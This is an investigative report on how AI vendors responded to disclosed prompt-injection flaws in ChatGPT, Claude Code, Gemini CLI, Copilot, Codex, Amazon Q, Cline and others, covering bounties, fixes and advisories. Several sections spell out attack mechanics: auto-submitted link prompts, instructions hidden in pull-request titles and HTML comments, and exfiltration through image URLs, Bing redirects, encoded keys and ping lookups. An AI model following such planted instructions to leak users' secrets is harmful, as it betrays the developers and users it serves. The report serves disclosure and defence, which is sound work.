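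Anthropic's rules limit payment to the first report of a flaw, and to one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation, or for one about a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination. It also warns that it will probably close reports about bypassing command approval in its coding agent, Claude Code, as duplicates while it works on a broader repair.

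Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix. It supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until Anthropic has given written confirmation. A researcher who follows this rule has little leverage if Anthropic takes a long time to fix the flaw.

Anthropic has a separate bounty for problems with the model's behaviour, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which admits researchers by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Labelling an injection report as a safety issue therefore removes it from the public programme, and the researcher may not get an answer elsewhere. In March 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on Claude's memory, and Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue. According to Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's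 Memory)*, Anthropic encouraged him to email the research to its model safety address, and he did so but never received a reply. Google's bounty has a category for lasting changes to a victim's AI environment, so Google might have treated a similar report as a security flaw.

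## ChatGPT: a link flaw that took two fixes and reports that were not accepted

Like Copilot and Claude Desktop, ChatGPT used to submit the prompt in a pre-filled link as soon as someone clicked it. Tenable reported this to OpenAI on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI released a fix to every user within 15 days. That fix failed, and a better one took until July. Other researchers later reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer tools loaded images chosen by an attacker. They had trouble getting their reports accepted.

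### The link and its two fixes

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes a link to ChatGPT with a prompt at the end of its address. When a user opened the link, ChatGPT copied the prompt into the input box and submitted it without asking. An attacker could use the prompt to save an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, where it would affect later conversations. To make the link look harmless, the attacker could use a prompt that requested a summary of a website and put the real instructions on that website. Tenable rated the flaw's severity as high.

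Tenable wrote to OpenAI a second time on 21 April. The next day, OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users, and on 30 April it said everyone had the fix. On 6 May Tenable noticed that the problem persisted. OpenAI asked for more information and, two days later, for ideas on how to fix it. Tenable suggested some, then asked for updates on 18 May and 4 June. OpenAI replied on 7 June that it was still working on the flaw.

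Tenable then warned OpenAI that it would publish on 14 July. On 11 July, 87 days after the original report, OpenAI said it had added a new protection. The deadline may have helped, since OpenAI replied one day after Tenable's last reminder.

OpenAI's July fix checks how the user reached ChatGPT to decide whether to submit a prompt automatically. When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the site a label called Sec-Fetch-Site. The label is "cross-site" if the person followed a link on an unrelated website, and "none" if they typed the address or used a bookmark. The browser sets the label, so the attacker's web page can't change it. Presumably a prompt from another website now waits for the user to press Enter, while one opened from the user's own bookmark is still submitted automatically. Anthropic's later fix for Claude Desktop made every prompt from a link wait.

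Tenable does not describe how the April version worked, so it is unclear why it failed.

### Tenable's other findings

The link flaw was one of seven weaknesses described in Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025. Several of the others bypassed a sensible precaution. ChatGPT uses a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that model can't see the user's memories or past messages. A malicious page could easily take over SearchGPT, but SearchGPT had nothing private to steal.

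Tenable's researchers made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instructions in what looked like its own earlier answer, and followed them. The user could not see the instructions because a display bug on the website hid text in a certain position at the start of a code block.

The attacker still needed ChatGPT to send the data out. Before ChatGPT displays a link or image, OpenAI's software checks the address with a service called url_safe. OpenAI introduced this check in December 2023, about eight months after it received a report that images could leak conversations, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The check always approved addresses on bing.com. Every website in Bing's search results has a bing.com address that forwards visitors to it,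 so an attacker could use one of those addresses to pass the check.

Bing's forwarding addresses are static, so an attacker can't add stolen text to them. Tenable got around this by creating a page for each letter of the alphabet and having ChatGPT load the pages in the order that spelled out the secret. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude used a similar method eight months later.

| Weakness | What an attacker could do with it | Did Tenable show it on ChatGPT 5? |
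|---|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | Take over SearchGPT when a user asked for a summary of the page | Yes |
| Search results | Take over SearchGPT when a user only asked a question | Yes |
| Pre-filled link | Submit a prompt after one click | No, and OpenAI had reported a fix in July |
| Bing addresses | Get links and images past url_safe | Yes |
| Conversation injection | Pass instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT | Yes |
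| Hidden text in code blocks | Keep those instructions out of sight | Yes |
| Memory injection | Make the theft continue in later conversations | No, only on the older ChatGPT 4o |

Tenable wrote that OpenAI had fixed some of the seven flaws but that several could still be exploited in ChatGPT 5. It did not list the fixed ones, so its demonstrations are the best guide to which flaws remained. OpenAI released ChatGPT 5 in August 2025, after telling Tenable that it had improved url_safe, so the improvement evidently had not blocked the route through Bing.

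Rehberger also reported gaps in the same check to OpenAI in October 2024. In 2025 he was surprised to find that some of them had not been fixed, as he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. One approved address was windows.net, where a customer of Microsoft's cloud service can open a storage account and read a log of the requests it receives. An approved list is a deterministic defence, but it protects users only if attackers cannot use any site on it to collect data.

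### ChatGPhish

On 29 April 2026, the security firm Permiso reported an attack that placed a fake warning in ChatGPT's answer. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* explains that the attacker puts instructions in a web page, telling the model to add an account notice in a set format after its summary. In the test, a user opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a real summary, then told the user that someone had added a new device to their account and gave them a link. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page.

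The notice could also contain a QR code. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the link filters on a work computer don't apply.

Both versions need the user to fall for the notice, but ChatGPT's website loaded the attacker's images automatically whether or not the user did. This gave the attacker's server the user's IP address, browser type and the time ChatGPT answered. Permiso called this data leakage, though it is a mild kind, because the attacker had chosen the image's address in advance and it could not carry anything from the user's conversations. An attacker who also ran the web page would have learned most of this when the user visited it. The attacker would gain more from the images if the page were on somebody else's site, such as a project description on GitHub, one of Permiso's examples.

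Permiso sent the report through Bugcrowd, the platform that runs OpenAI's bounty. In the title, Permiso claimed cross-site scripting, phishing and data theft, although its published account does not show any of the attacker's code running in ChatGPT. The next day, the report was marked not reproducible because it lacked detail. On 1 May, Permiso sent a new version with more steps and screenshots, and removed cross-site scripting from the title. That report was marked "not applicable" the same day and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso's timeline lists a further exchange about the impact on 7 May and no decision after it. The firm published its findings on 29 May.

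OpenAI may have been working on a repair when it labeled the report a "duplicate", but if it had rejected the earlier report, the label was another rejection. The earlier report isn't public, so readers can't tell which happened. The Hacker News (2026) covered the attack without a response from OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a fix since.

The decision resembles Google's reply to FireTail, since most of the harm depended on deceiving a person. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) likewise noted that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. But when Tenable planted a phishing link in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google fixed the flaw by no longer making links in log summaries clickable. The same fix would make ChatGPT less useful, because its users expect links to sources. Blocking outside images in page summaries, or marking which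 links came from the page, would affect users less.

### The log viewer

The best-documented complaint about a rejected report concerns the log that OpenAI gives developers at companies that build their own assistants on its models. The log is a page showing what the models wrote, and ordinary ChatGPT users never see it. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors the AI tools companies buy, shows in *OpenAI API Logs* how an outsider could steal data through this page.

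PromptArmor built an imitation of a tool that banks use to check new customers. The tool gave the model a customer's passport and financial details, along with text from the internet that contained a planted instruction. The model followed the instruction and wrote an answer with an image whose address contained the customer's details. The bank's software flagged the answer as suspicious and blocked it, so nothing leaked.

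A developer then opened OpenAI's log to see what had gone wrong. The log displayed the blocked answer with its formatting, and when the developer's browser loaded the image, it sent the customer's details to the attacker. Blocking the answer made the attack more likely to succeed, because developers look at blocked answers. A user who clicked "thumbs down" on an odd reply could have the same effect. PromptArmor found that several of OpenAI's preview pages for testing new assistants also loaded such images.

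The bank had blocked the image in its own product and had no control over how OpenAI displayed its log, though it could be blamed for giving a model private data and text from strangers at the same time. Following Willison's advice about the lethal trifecta would have prevented this attack.

PromptArmor reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025. It sent steps for reproducing the attack on 20 November and answered questions on three later days. On 4 December the report was marked not applicable. After PromptArmor published its account, OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026 and said a fix was under way. PromptArmor added a correction saying that Bugcrowd had triaged the report and OpenAI had not seen it.

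So the early complaint that OpenAI had dismissed the flaw was partly wrong. People hired by OpenAI did dismiss it, but the company's own staff confirmed the flaw after reading about it. PromptArmor's page does not record whether or when OpenAI finished fixing it. At least one other person complained online that a December report of a leak in Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for assembling assistants, had also been closed as "not applicable", but gave no checkable details.

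OpenAI has treated another Agent Builder problem as the customer's responsibility. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes an attack in which a malicious entry in an online form made a sales assistant email a company's customer records to the attacker. A filter that used a language model failed to stop it. OpenAI knew of the issue and recommended protections for its users to set up. Leaving protection to the customer is more reasonable here than for the log viewer, because the customer decides whether an assistant may send email.

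### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023. By March 2026 it had paid for 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. A July 2024 version of the rules excluded anything to do with "the content of model prompts and responses" unless it also had a directly verifiable effect on security. OpenAI said such problems are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

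People can disagree about how that rule applies to the log viewer. Someone who focuses on the model writing a strange image address may see a problem with a response, which is out of scope, while someone who focuses on the log page loading the image will see an ordinary web flaw with an obvious fix. PromptArmor accepted that injections are hard to triage because they don't fit the existing categories well. Most reports got their initial priority from Bugcrowd's table of flaw types, though OpenAI could change that priority.

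The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI added in March 2026, covers prompt injections more clearly. It accepts attacks that reliably hijack a victim's assistant and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI says its safety and security teams triage the reports and can move them between the two programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one need not be rejected for that reason. ChatGPhish, reported a month later, was still a doubtful fit because ChatGPT only displayed a false notice and an IP address may not count as sensitive information.

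The payment for a report depends on which programme handles it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety programme pays at most $7,500, for severe problems that occur consistently and are reported with clear suggestions for a fix. OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. Unless OpenAI has also raised the safety rewards, an injection report handled by the safety programme can earn at most a quarter of the maximum base payment for an ordinary critical flaw.

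Outsiders will rarely find OpenAI's severity ratings for these flaws. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. Most flaws in ChatGPT are on those servers, and OpenAI has not promised, as Microsoft has, to publish critical cloud flaws.

### Impact, category or reader

Two reports that OpenAI did accept help to explain the rejections. One concerned another injection that leaked data through an image. In April 2026 PromptArmor showed that a planted email could take over Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which had recently begun handling everyday tasks such as email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who asks Codex to review their inbox. Without any further action from the user, Codex then produces an image whose address fills in the attacker's Google form with the text of the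 user's other emails and submits it.

PromptArmor reported this flaw on 21 April. Staff at HackerOne, a rival of Bugcrowd, asked for more details on 6 May and validated the report on 14 May. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time PromptArmor described it publicly on 21 May. PromptArmor does not explain why this report went through HackerOne when OpenAI's public bounties were on Bugcrowd.

*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes the other accepted report, which did not involve prompt injection. A shared ChatGPT conversation ran the attacker's code in the browser of anyone who opened it while signed in. The code could read the victim's private chats and act as the victim on ChatGPT's website. OpenAI rated the flaw P1, the highest of Bugcrowd's five priorities, and fixed it on 26 October 2026, the same month Goyal's team found it.

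| Report | What the victim did | What the attacker gained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable, pre-filled link | Clicked a link | Control of the prompt, with possible lasting effects on memory | Fixed in 87 days, after a failed attempt |
| PromptArmor, log viewer | Opened a log | Customers' personal data | Not applicable, then accepted after 66 days |
| Permiso, ChatGPhish | Asked for a summary | An IP address, or more if the victim believed the notice | Not applicable, then duplicate |
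| PromptArmor, Codex | Asked for help with email | The text of private emails | Fixed within 30 days |
| Goyal, shared conversation | Clicked a link | Control of the victim's ChatGPT account | P1, fixed within the month |

OpenAI fixed both flaws that required a user to click, and gave Goyal's its top priority. It closed the log viewer report, although that flaw required no click beyond a developer's normal work.

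Impact explains more of the difference in OpenAI's responses. Codex and ChatGPhish were both indirect injections that made OpenAI's software load an outside image, and researchers reported them eight days apart. The Codex flaw leaked private emails, while ChatGPhish leaked an IP address, and only the Codex flaw has a confirmed fix. The type of flaw may explain some of the rest, since Goyal's was a conventional flaw that triage staff could recognise at once, but the Codex case shows that an injection report could also get through triage.

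Neither explains what happened to the log viewer. The flaw and its impact were the same in December and January, but the answer changed when OpenAI's staff looked at it. This is the clearest sign in these cases that it mattered who read the report. However, PromptArmor's article had also reached the front page of the forum Hacker News by then, and OpenAI may have given the flaw more attention than it would have given the same report in private.

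Decisions by outside triage staff can't account for every rejection. Permiso attributes the first reply about ChatGPhish to OpenAI itself, and HackerOne's staff validated the Codex report. A researcher who suspects that a platform has misjudged a report may be able to contact the company directly. In April 2025 the contact file on OpenAI's website listed Bugcrowd first but also gave an email address for the company.

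## One attack on three coding agents, and three different answers

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that an attacker could steal secret keys from one of its coding agents by putting instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then used the same kind of injection on agents made by Google and by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three companies confirmed the problem. Anthropic paid $100 for the report, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, and the other two companies' ratings are not public.

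### How an agent gives away its keys

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, any user can usually open an issue, which reports a bug or makes a request, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. The project's owners can use a service called GitHub Actions to run software automatically when someone opens either one. Some use it to run AI agents that sort the issues or review the changes.

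The agent runs on a temporary computer and needs keys, such as one for the AI company's model and one for posting on GitHub. Owners usually supply the keys as environment variables, which are settings that programs on the computer can read. An agent that can run commands can therefore read its own keys.

An attacker opens an issue that tells the agent to look up the keys and include them in its reply. The agent has to read the issue, and if it follows the instructions, it posts the keys where the attacker can see them. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control*, named the attack after "command and control", the method hackers use to direct machines they have taken over. The attacker needs no server, because the instructions and the stolen keys both travel through GitHub. A company can stop an assistant from loading outside images, but this channel is hard to close because an agent that reviews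 code has to post its review somewhere.

### Three versions of the attack

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the title of each pull request into the prompt and started Claude with no limits on its tools and access to every environment variable. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run a command that lists running programs and their settings, and Claude published the keys it found in a comment as a "security finding". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that an attacker could then change the title to something innocent, close the pull request and delete Claude's comment.

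Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues. The researchers added text that imitated a section of trusted instructions, and Gemini posted its own key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent writes code to resolve an issue once a developer assigns the issue to it. Guan hid his instructions in the issue as an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display, so the developer who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request. GitHub had added three defences that the other two agents lacked. It removed sensitive variables from the commands Copilot ran, scanned Copilot's code for keys before publishing it, and used a firewall to block connections to most outside servers. Guan got past all three. The keys were still readable in the program that had started the commands, encoding them hid them from the scanner, and Copilot sent them to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow.

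| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | October 2025 | Not published | Not published |
| What the victim had to do | Nothing | Nothing | Assign the issue to Copilot |
| Vendor's rating | 9.3, later 9.4 (critical) | Not published | Not published |
| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Vendor's response | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
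| CVE or advisory by 18 April 2026 | None | None | None |

Guan's account confirms Lyons's report of the $100 and the increase in the score from 9.3 to 9.4. Guan first showed only that Claude would run a harmless command. When Anthropic asked whether he could also steal keys, he showed that he could, which may be why the score rose. Google's payment doesn't indicate a particular rating, because its older programme for abuse risks paid $1,337 for three different combinations of impact and probability.

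GitHub first closed Guan's report as informative. It told him the issue was already known, posed no significant security risk, and could not be reproduced by its staff. Guan replied with code extracted from Copilot's software, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to keep these keys away from Copilot's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, but still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

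The three products differ too much for this comparison to be a true experiment, but the need for a click doesn't seem to explain the companies' different responses. Only the Copilot attack needed the victim to click, and GitHub did not give that as a reason for closing the report. GitHub also paid five times as much for that attack as Anthropic paid for one that needed no click.

None of the three companies removed the cause. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that Google's new instructions leave Gemini with the same tools as before. Anthropic blocked the command Guan used, but he points out that another common command can read the same information. He did not try a full attack on the repaired version.

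### A critical score and $100

A CVSS score does not account for how many people are exposed, and in this case the number may have been small. StepSecurity's *anthropics/claude-code-security-review* lists 126 open-source projects that use the tool, though private projects may use it too.

Many of those projects were probably safe from strangers. GitHub Actions normally withholds a project's keys when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project, according to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Anthropic's sample configuration keeps this default. But VentureBeat adds that most AI agents need a different setting that supplies the keys, so some owners will have switched to it.

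Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 suggest another possible explanation for the low payment. They allow $100 for a report that leads only to a documentation warning. If Anthropic had a similar rule in November 2025, when it paid Guan, the payment would have depended on what Anthropic decided to change, not on the score. The rule doesn't fit the case exactly, because Anthropic also blocked a command. VentureBeat attributes the low payment to the way Anthropic's programme separates flaws in agent tools from flaws in model safety, but does not explain why that separation would make the payment so low.

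### A lower score and a faster repair

Anthropic responded very differently to a flaw in a related product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, which project owners can use for many tasks besides security reviews. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described the flaw on 1 June 2026. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, which sells security testing.

The action was supposed to accept instructions only from people with permission to change the project's code. Its check exempted GitHub Apps, automated accounts that Anthropic assumed a project's owners had installed. But anyone can create a GitHub App, and the app can open an issue on any public project without the owners installing it. An attacker could therefore use one to get an issue past the check.

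The issue in RyotaK's demonstration looked like an error message. Claude treated this as a failure to read the issue and followed the commands in the text to recover. It read the environment variables and wrote them into the issue, including credentials that an attacker could exchange for a key with permission to change the project's code. Anthropic used a similar workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that depended on it.

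RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and within four days Anthropic changed the action to reject GitHub Apps by default. He then reported that Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting issues mistakenly let anyone start Claude. Between February and April, Anthropic stopped publishing summaries of Claude's work by default, removed keys from the commands Claude ran, and made Claude ignore issues that someone had edited after the workflow started. All the fixes are in version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 under CVSS version 4.0 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total, 48 times what it paid Guan.

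Guan does not say which version of CVSS produced his 9.4, so the scores may not be directly comparable. Still, Anthropic did much more about the flaws with the lower score. It may have worked faster because the attack threatened its own code. It also had a specific security rule to repair, because its documentation said that only people with write access could start the action, but it had not promised that Security Review could safely handle a stranger's text.

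GitHub's decision fits this explanation, because the company reopened Guan's report after he showed that Copilot's software was designed to prevent the theft. A later flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which Anthropic rated 7.5, also fits. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* argues that the flaw was not ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker's text got past a cutoff that should have excluded anything written after a maintainer's approval.

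Microsoft (2026) found a further gap in the same action. On 29 April it reported to Anthropic that Claude's commands now ran without access to the keys, but its file-reading tool lacked the same protection. Microsoft's researchers told Claude to read a system file containing the keys and leave out the first seven characters of one, so that neither Claude nor GitHub's scanner would recognise it. Anthropic blocked access to such files six days after the report. Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability in Anthropic's product, although GitHub had described a similar exposure in Copilot as an architectural limitation.

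### Who sets the permissions

Anthropic argues that Security Review was not meant for text from strangers. In the tool's documentation, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, Anthropic warns that the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests) and recommends a GitHub setting that makes outside contributors wait for approval before it runs. By VentureBeat's account, this means that owners who let the agent read outsiders' pull requests accept the extra risk and must restrict its permissions. Anthropic likewise writes in its general documentation for Claude Code that the agent "only has the permissions you grant it". Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has also argued that security is a shared responsibility.

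This argument has some merit, because owners, not Anthropic, decide which keys to supply and whose pull requests start the agent. The approval setting would probably have stopped Guan's attack on Claude, because the malicious instructions were in the title, where a maintainer could read them. It would be less reliable against hidden instructions like those in the Copilot attack.

But Anthropic, not the owners, chose some of the permissions that mattered. Its software gave Claude unrestricted tools, and the documentation lists no setting for limiting them. Guan argues that a code reviewer should receive only the tools it needs. Anthropic could have made this change for everyone without having to solve prompt injection.

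The restriction to trusted pull requests also conflicts with Anthropic's help page, which tells owners that the tool will "automatically review every pull request" once installed. A project has more reason to check code from strangers than code from its own developers.

RyotaK found a clearer contradiction in the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic warned in its security documentation that letting people without write access start the action was risky, but its sample workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it. Many projects copied the sample. Anthropic's documentation did make an exception for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those for sorting issues. RyotaK showed that even those permissions could let an attacker take over a project if its owners also used Anthropic's default workflow. The attacker could steal the key for editing issues, wait for a trusted person to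 ask Claude for help, and insert instructions into that person's issue.

On 17 February 2026, attackers exploited a similar mistake at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. They stole a publishing key and released a tampered version of the assistant, which stayed available for about eight hours, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*.

In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) reports that in August the firm Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Novee found them in the companies' own projects, which used the default configurations. If the companies that make these agents did not configure them safely, it is unrealistic to expect most customers to.

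RyotaK advises against letting outsiders start Claude, even with tight permissions. He says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Even an owner who sets the right permissions depends on Anthropic's software to enforce them.

### Users who were never told

A warning in the documentation helps people who are about to install a tool, but existing users have little reason to reread the instructions. Anthropic's sample configuration for Security Review always uses the latest version of the code, so owners who copied it automatically got the change that blocked the command, but they still had to find the new warning themselves.

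Other owners "pin" a tool to one version so that it does not update without their knowledge. They received neither the blocked command nor the warning. Guan told Lyons that he knew of such users and that, without an advisory, they "may never know they are vulnerable". VentureBeat notes that software used to check a company's tools against public lists of CVEs had no CVE to match. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, criticised vendors for quietly changing their documentation and leaving customers to deal with the problem. It accepted that vendors cannot fully fix prompt injection, but they could still have published an advisory.

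Google published an advisory on other flaws in the same product on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan published his research. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which describes two weaknesses and gives them a score of 10.0. One was that Gemini ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted commands when it ran in a mode that skips approval. Google acknowledged that an attacker could use prompt injection to exploit this and run code. The other was that Gemini automatically trusted settings in a project's files. An attack using those settings received a CVE in June, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026).

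Anthropic has also published an advisory for the Claude Code GitHub Action. An attacker could put a settings file in a pull request and make the action run any program they chose when it worked on that request. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) gives the history of what appears to be the same flaw. A HackerOne bot closed Tenable's report after one day as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report that day with a low severity, then raised it to medium nine days later. By 24 March, 40 days after the report, Anthropic had released a fix. The advisory came out in June, rated moderate (OSV, *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, 2026), and the CVE followed in July.

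| Flaw in Anthropic's tools | Anthropic's rating | Response | Advisory or CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan, Security Review | Critical (9.4) | Blocked one command and added a warning | None by 18 April 2026 |
| RyotaK, GitHub Action | High (7.8) | First fix in 4 days, more over the next three months | No CVE, according to trackr.live |
| Microsoft, GitHub Action | Not published | Fixed in 6 days | No CVE, according to trackr.live |
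| Tenable, GitHub Action | Medium | Fixed in 40 days | Both |

Anthropic therefore published an advisory for a medium-severity flaw but not for the one it rated critical, possibly because only the medium-severity flaw, in the settings file, had a complete fix in a version that customers could install. Security Review remained vulnerable to injection and had no numbered releases. But that does not explain why RyotaK's flaw has no CVE, since Anthropic fixed it in a numbered version. Anthropic also didn't need version numbers to warn people about Security Review, because an advisory can identify the code change that contains a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the record for the settings-file flaw, identifies the fix by both version number and code change.

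## Reports left open past the deadline: the Month of AI Bugs and Cursor

A company that receives a private report of a flaw can delay the repair with few consequences while the researcher stays silent, because its customers don't know about the danger and keep using the product. Many researchers therefore tell the company when they will publish, often 90 or 120 days after the report, and publish then whether or not a fix exists. In August 2025 Rehberger published a month of posts about flaws in AI products, many of which vendors had not fixed. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard publicly disclosed a flaw in the code editor Cursor, seven months after reporting it.

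### Where the deadlines came from

CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, set a six-month limit in 2010 and later cut it to 120 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began in 2014 with a 90-day limit, which many other researchers copied.

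A deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw. If the company misses it, publication gives customers a chance to protect themselves, but it also exposes the unfixed flaw to attackers. Researchers who accept that risk argue that attackers may already know of the flaw, and that companies work faster when they believe the researcher will publish on the deadline.

Companies can't eliminate prompt injection in 90 days, but they can often close the channel through which an attack sends out data. When they can't, publishing the flaw can still warn users, although it can't force companies to fix it completely.

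### The Month of AI Bugs

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the 29 posts in Rehberger's series, most of them about coding agents. He found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). The table sorts 19 of the posts by what the vendor had done by the time he published them.

| Status at publication | Posts | Vendors and products |
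|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | Amazon (Amazon Q Developer, 3; Kiro, 1), Sourcegraph (Amp, 3), GitHub (Copilot, 1) |
| Acknowledged without a complete fix | 4 | Google (Jules, 3), Butterfly Effect (Manus, 1) |
| Unanswered, apart from any confirmation of receipt | 7 | Cognition (Devin, 3), Windsurf (3), Cline (1) |

These counts are minimums. Rehberger also wrote about flaws in Cursor and Claude Code that had CVEs, which usually means a fix exists, and about gaps in ChatGPT's link check that OpenAI had left open. His other posts covered OpenAI's Codex, the coding agent OpenHands, an Anthropic add-on, research agents in general, another Windsurf problem and a demonstration of a self-spreading attack.

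All eight fixed flaws were in tools that run on the developer's own computer, where a vendor can make the tool ask before it does something risky. Devin, Jules and Manus run on machines in the cloud and often work unattended, so frequent requests for approval would defeat their purpose. Halfway through the series, Willison (2025) similarly suggested in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had mostly left flaws open where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

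That explanation is incomplete. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger says he advised Cognition to block Devin's outbound connections by default. Codex already restricted internet access this way. Devin, Jules and Manus also loaded images from unknown servers, which their makers could have stopped without making the agents much less useful. Windsurf and Cline, whose flaws Rehberger published after Willison's article, run on the developer's computer and could have asked for approval.

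Google's response to one Jules report shows that demonstrating harm could make little difference. Rehberger used instructions in a GitHub issue to make Jules download and run malware, which gave him remote control of the machine it worked on. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* records that Google classified this as an abuse risk and closed the report after 12 days as an issue it was already tracking. Google did not answer his questions about when it would fix the problem.

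Rehberger sometimes published before the customary 90 days had passed. He published the three Jules posts 74 to 84 days after the corresponding reports, although Google had known since February 2024 that its models followed invisible instructions. He gave Cognition 122 days before publishing the first post about Devin.

### Two ways to steal a secrets file

Rehberger's reports on Amazon Q Developer and Cline described nearly the same harm. In both attacks, a developer asked the agent to explain a file that contained planted instructions. The agent then read a separate file of passwords and keys and sent some of its contents to the attacker without asking the developer for approval.

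The attacks on Amazon Q and Cline differed in how they sent the secret out. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that Amazon Q could run certain commands without approval because Amazon had classed them as read-only. One of them, ping, checks whether another computer is reachable, which starts with looking up the computer's name on the internet. An attacker who controls the name can see the lookup, so Rehberger had Amazon Q put the secret in the name. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes how Cline leaked the secret in the address of an image.

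| | Amazon Q Developer | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 5 July 2025 | 29 May 2025 |
| Where Rehberger sent it | Email, then HackerOne | The project's security page on GitHub |
| First response | Amazon added its AI products to the HackerOne programme | Nobody appeared to be assessing reports |
| Result | Fixed after 24 days | Unfixed after 90 days |

After 35 days, Rehberger opened a public issue to tell Cline that nobody was looking at its security reports. Somebody closed the issue the same day, but no discussion of the flaw followed.

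Severity doesn't explain why Amazon fixed its flaw and Cline didn't. Rehberger considered both flaws serious, both needed the same action from the developer, and both were simple to fix. Amazon made its agent ask before running the commands, and Cline could have blocked images from unknown servers. Cline may never have rated its flaw, since nobody seems to have triaged the report. Amazon had people who could handle its report, though Rehberger had to find them first.

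Rehberger had also found that an injection could make Amazon Q run any command on the developer's computer. Amazon fixed that flaw in 13 days but was less willing to tell its customers about it. It asked him to delay publication while it arranged a CVE. Four weeks later it refused to issue one, saying the attack "first requires system compromise", as Embrace The Red reports. Rehberger did not understand this reasoning, because the attack needed only a planted comment in a file that the developer asked about.

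On 7 October 2025, about seven weeks after those posts, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published a security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), that listed the fixed versions and referred to Rehberger's series. Amazon had released the fixes before he published, so publicity did not cause them, but it probably caused the bulletin. AWS described the ping flaw as a possible leak of "metadata", a mild term for the key theft Rehberger had shown.

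### What changed after the posts

Publicity had a clearer effect on Windsurf. The company confirmed receipt of Rehberger's reports in early June and then stopped answering him. After the series began, it contacted him and said it would work on fixes, but Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* gives no date for them. Business troubles may have contributed to the silence. Windsurf lost its chief executive and core members of its team that summer, and in July it agreed to be bought by Cognition, which was also ignoring Rehberger's questions.

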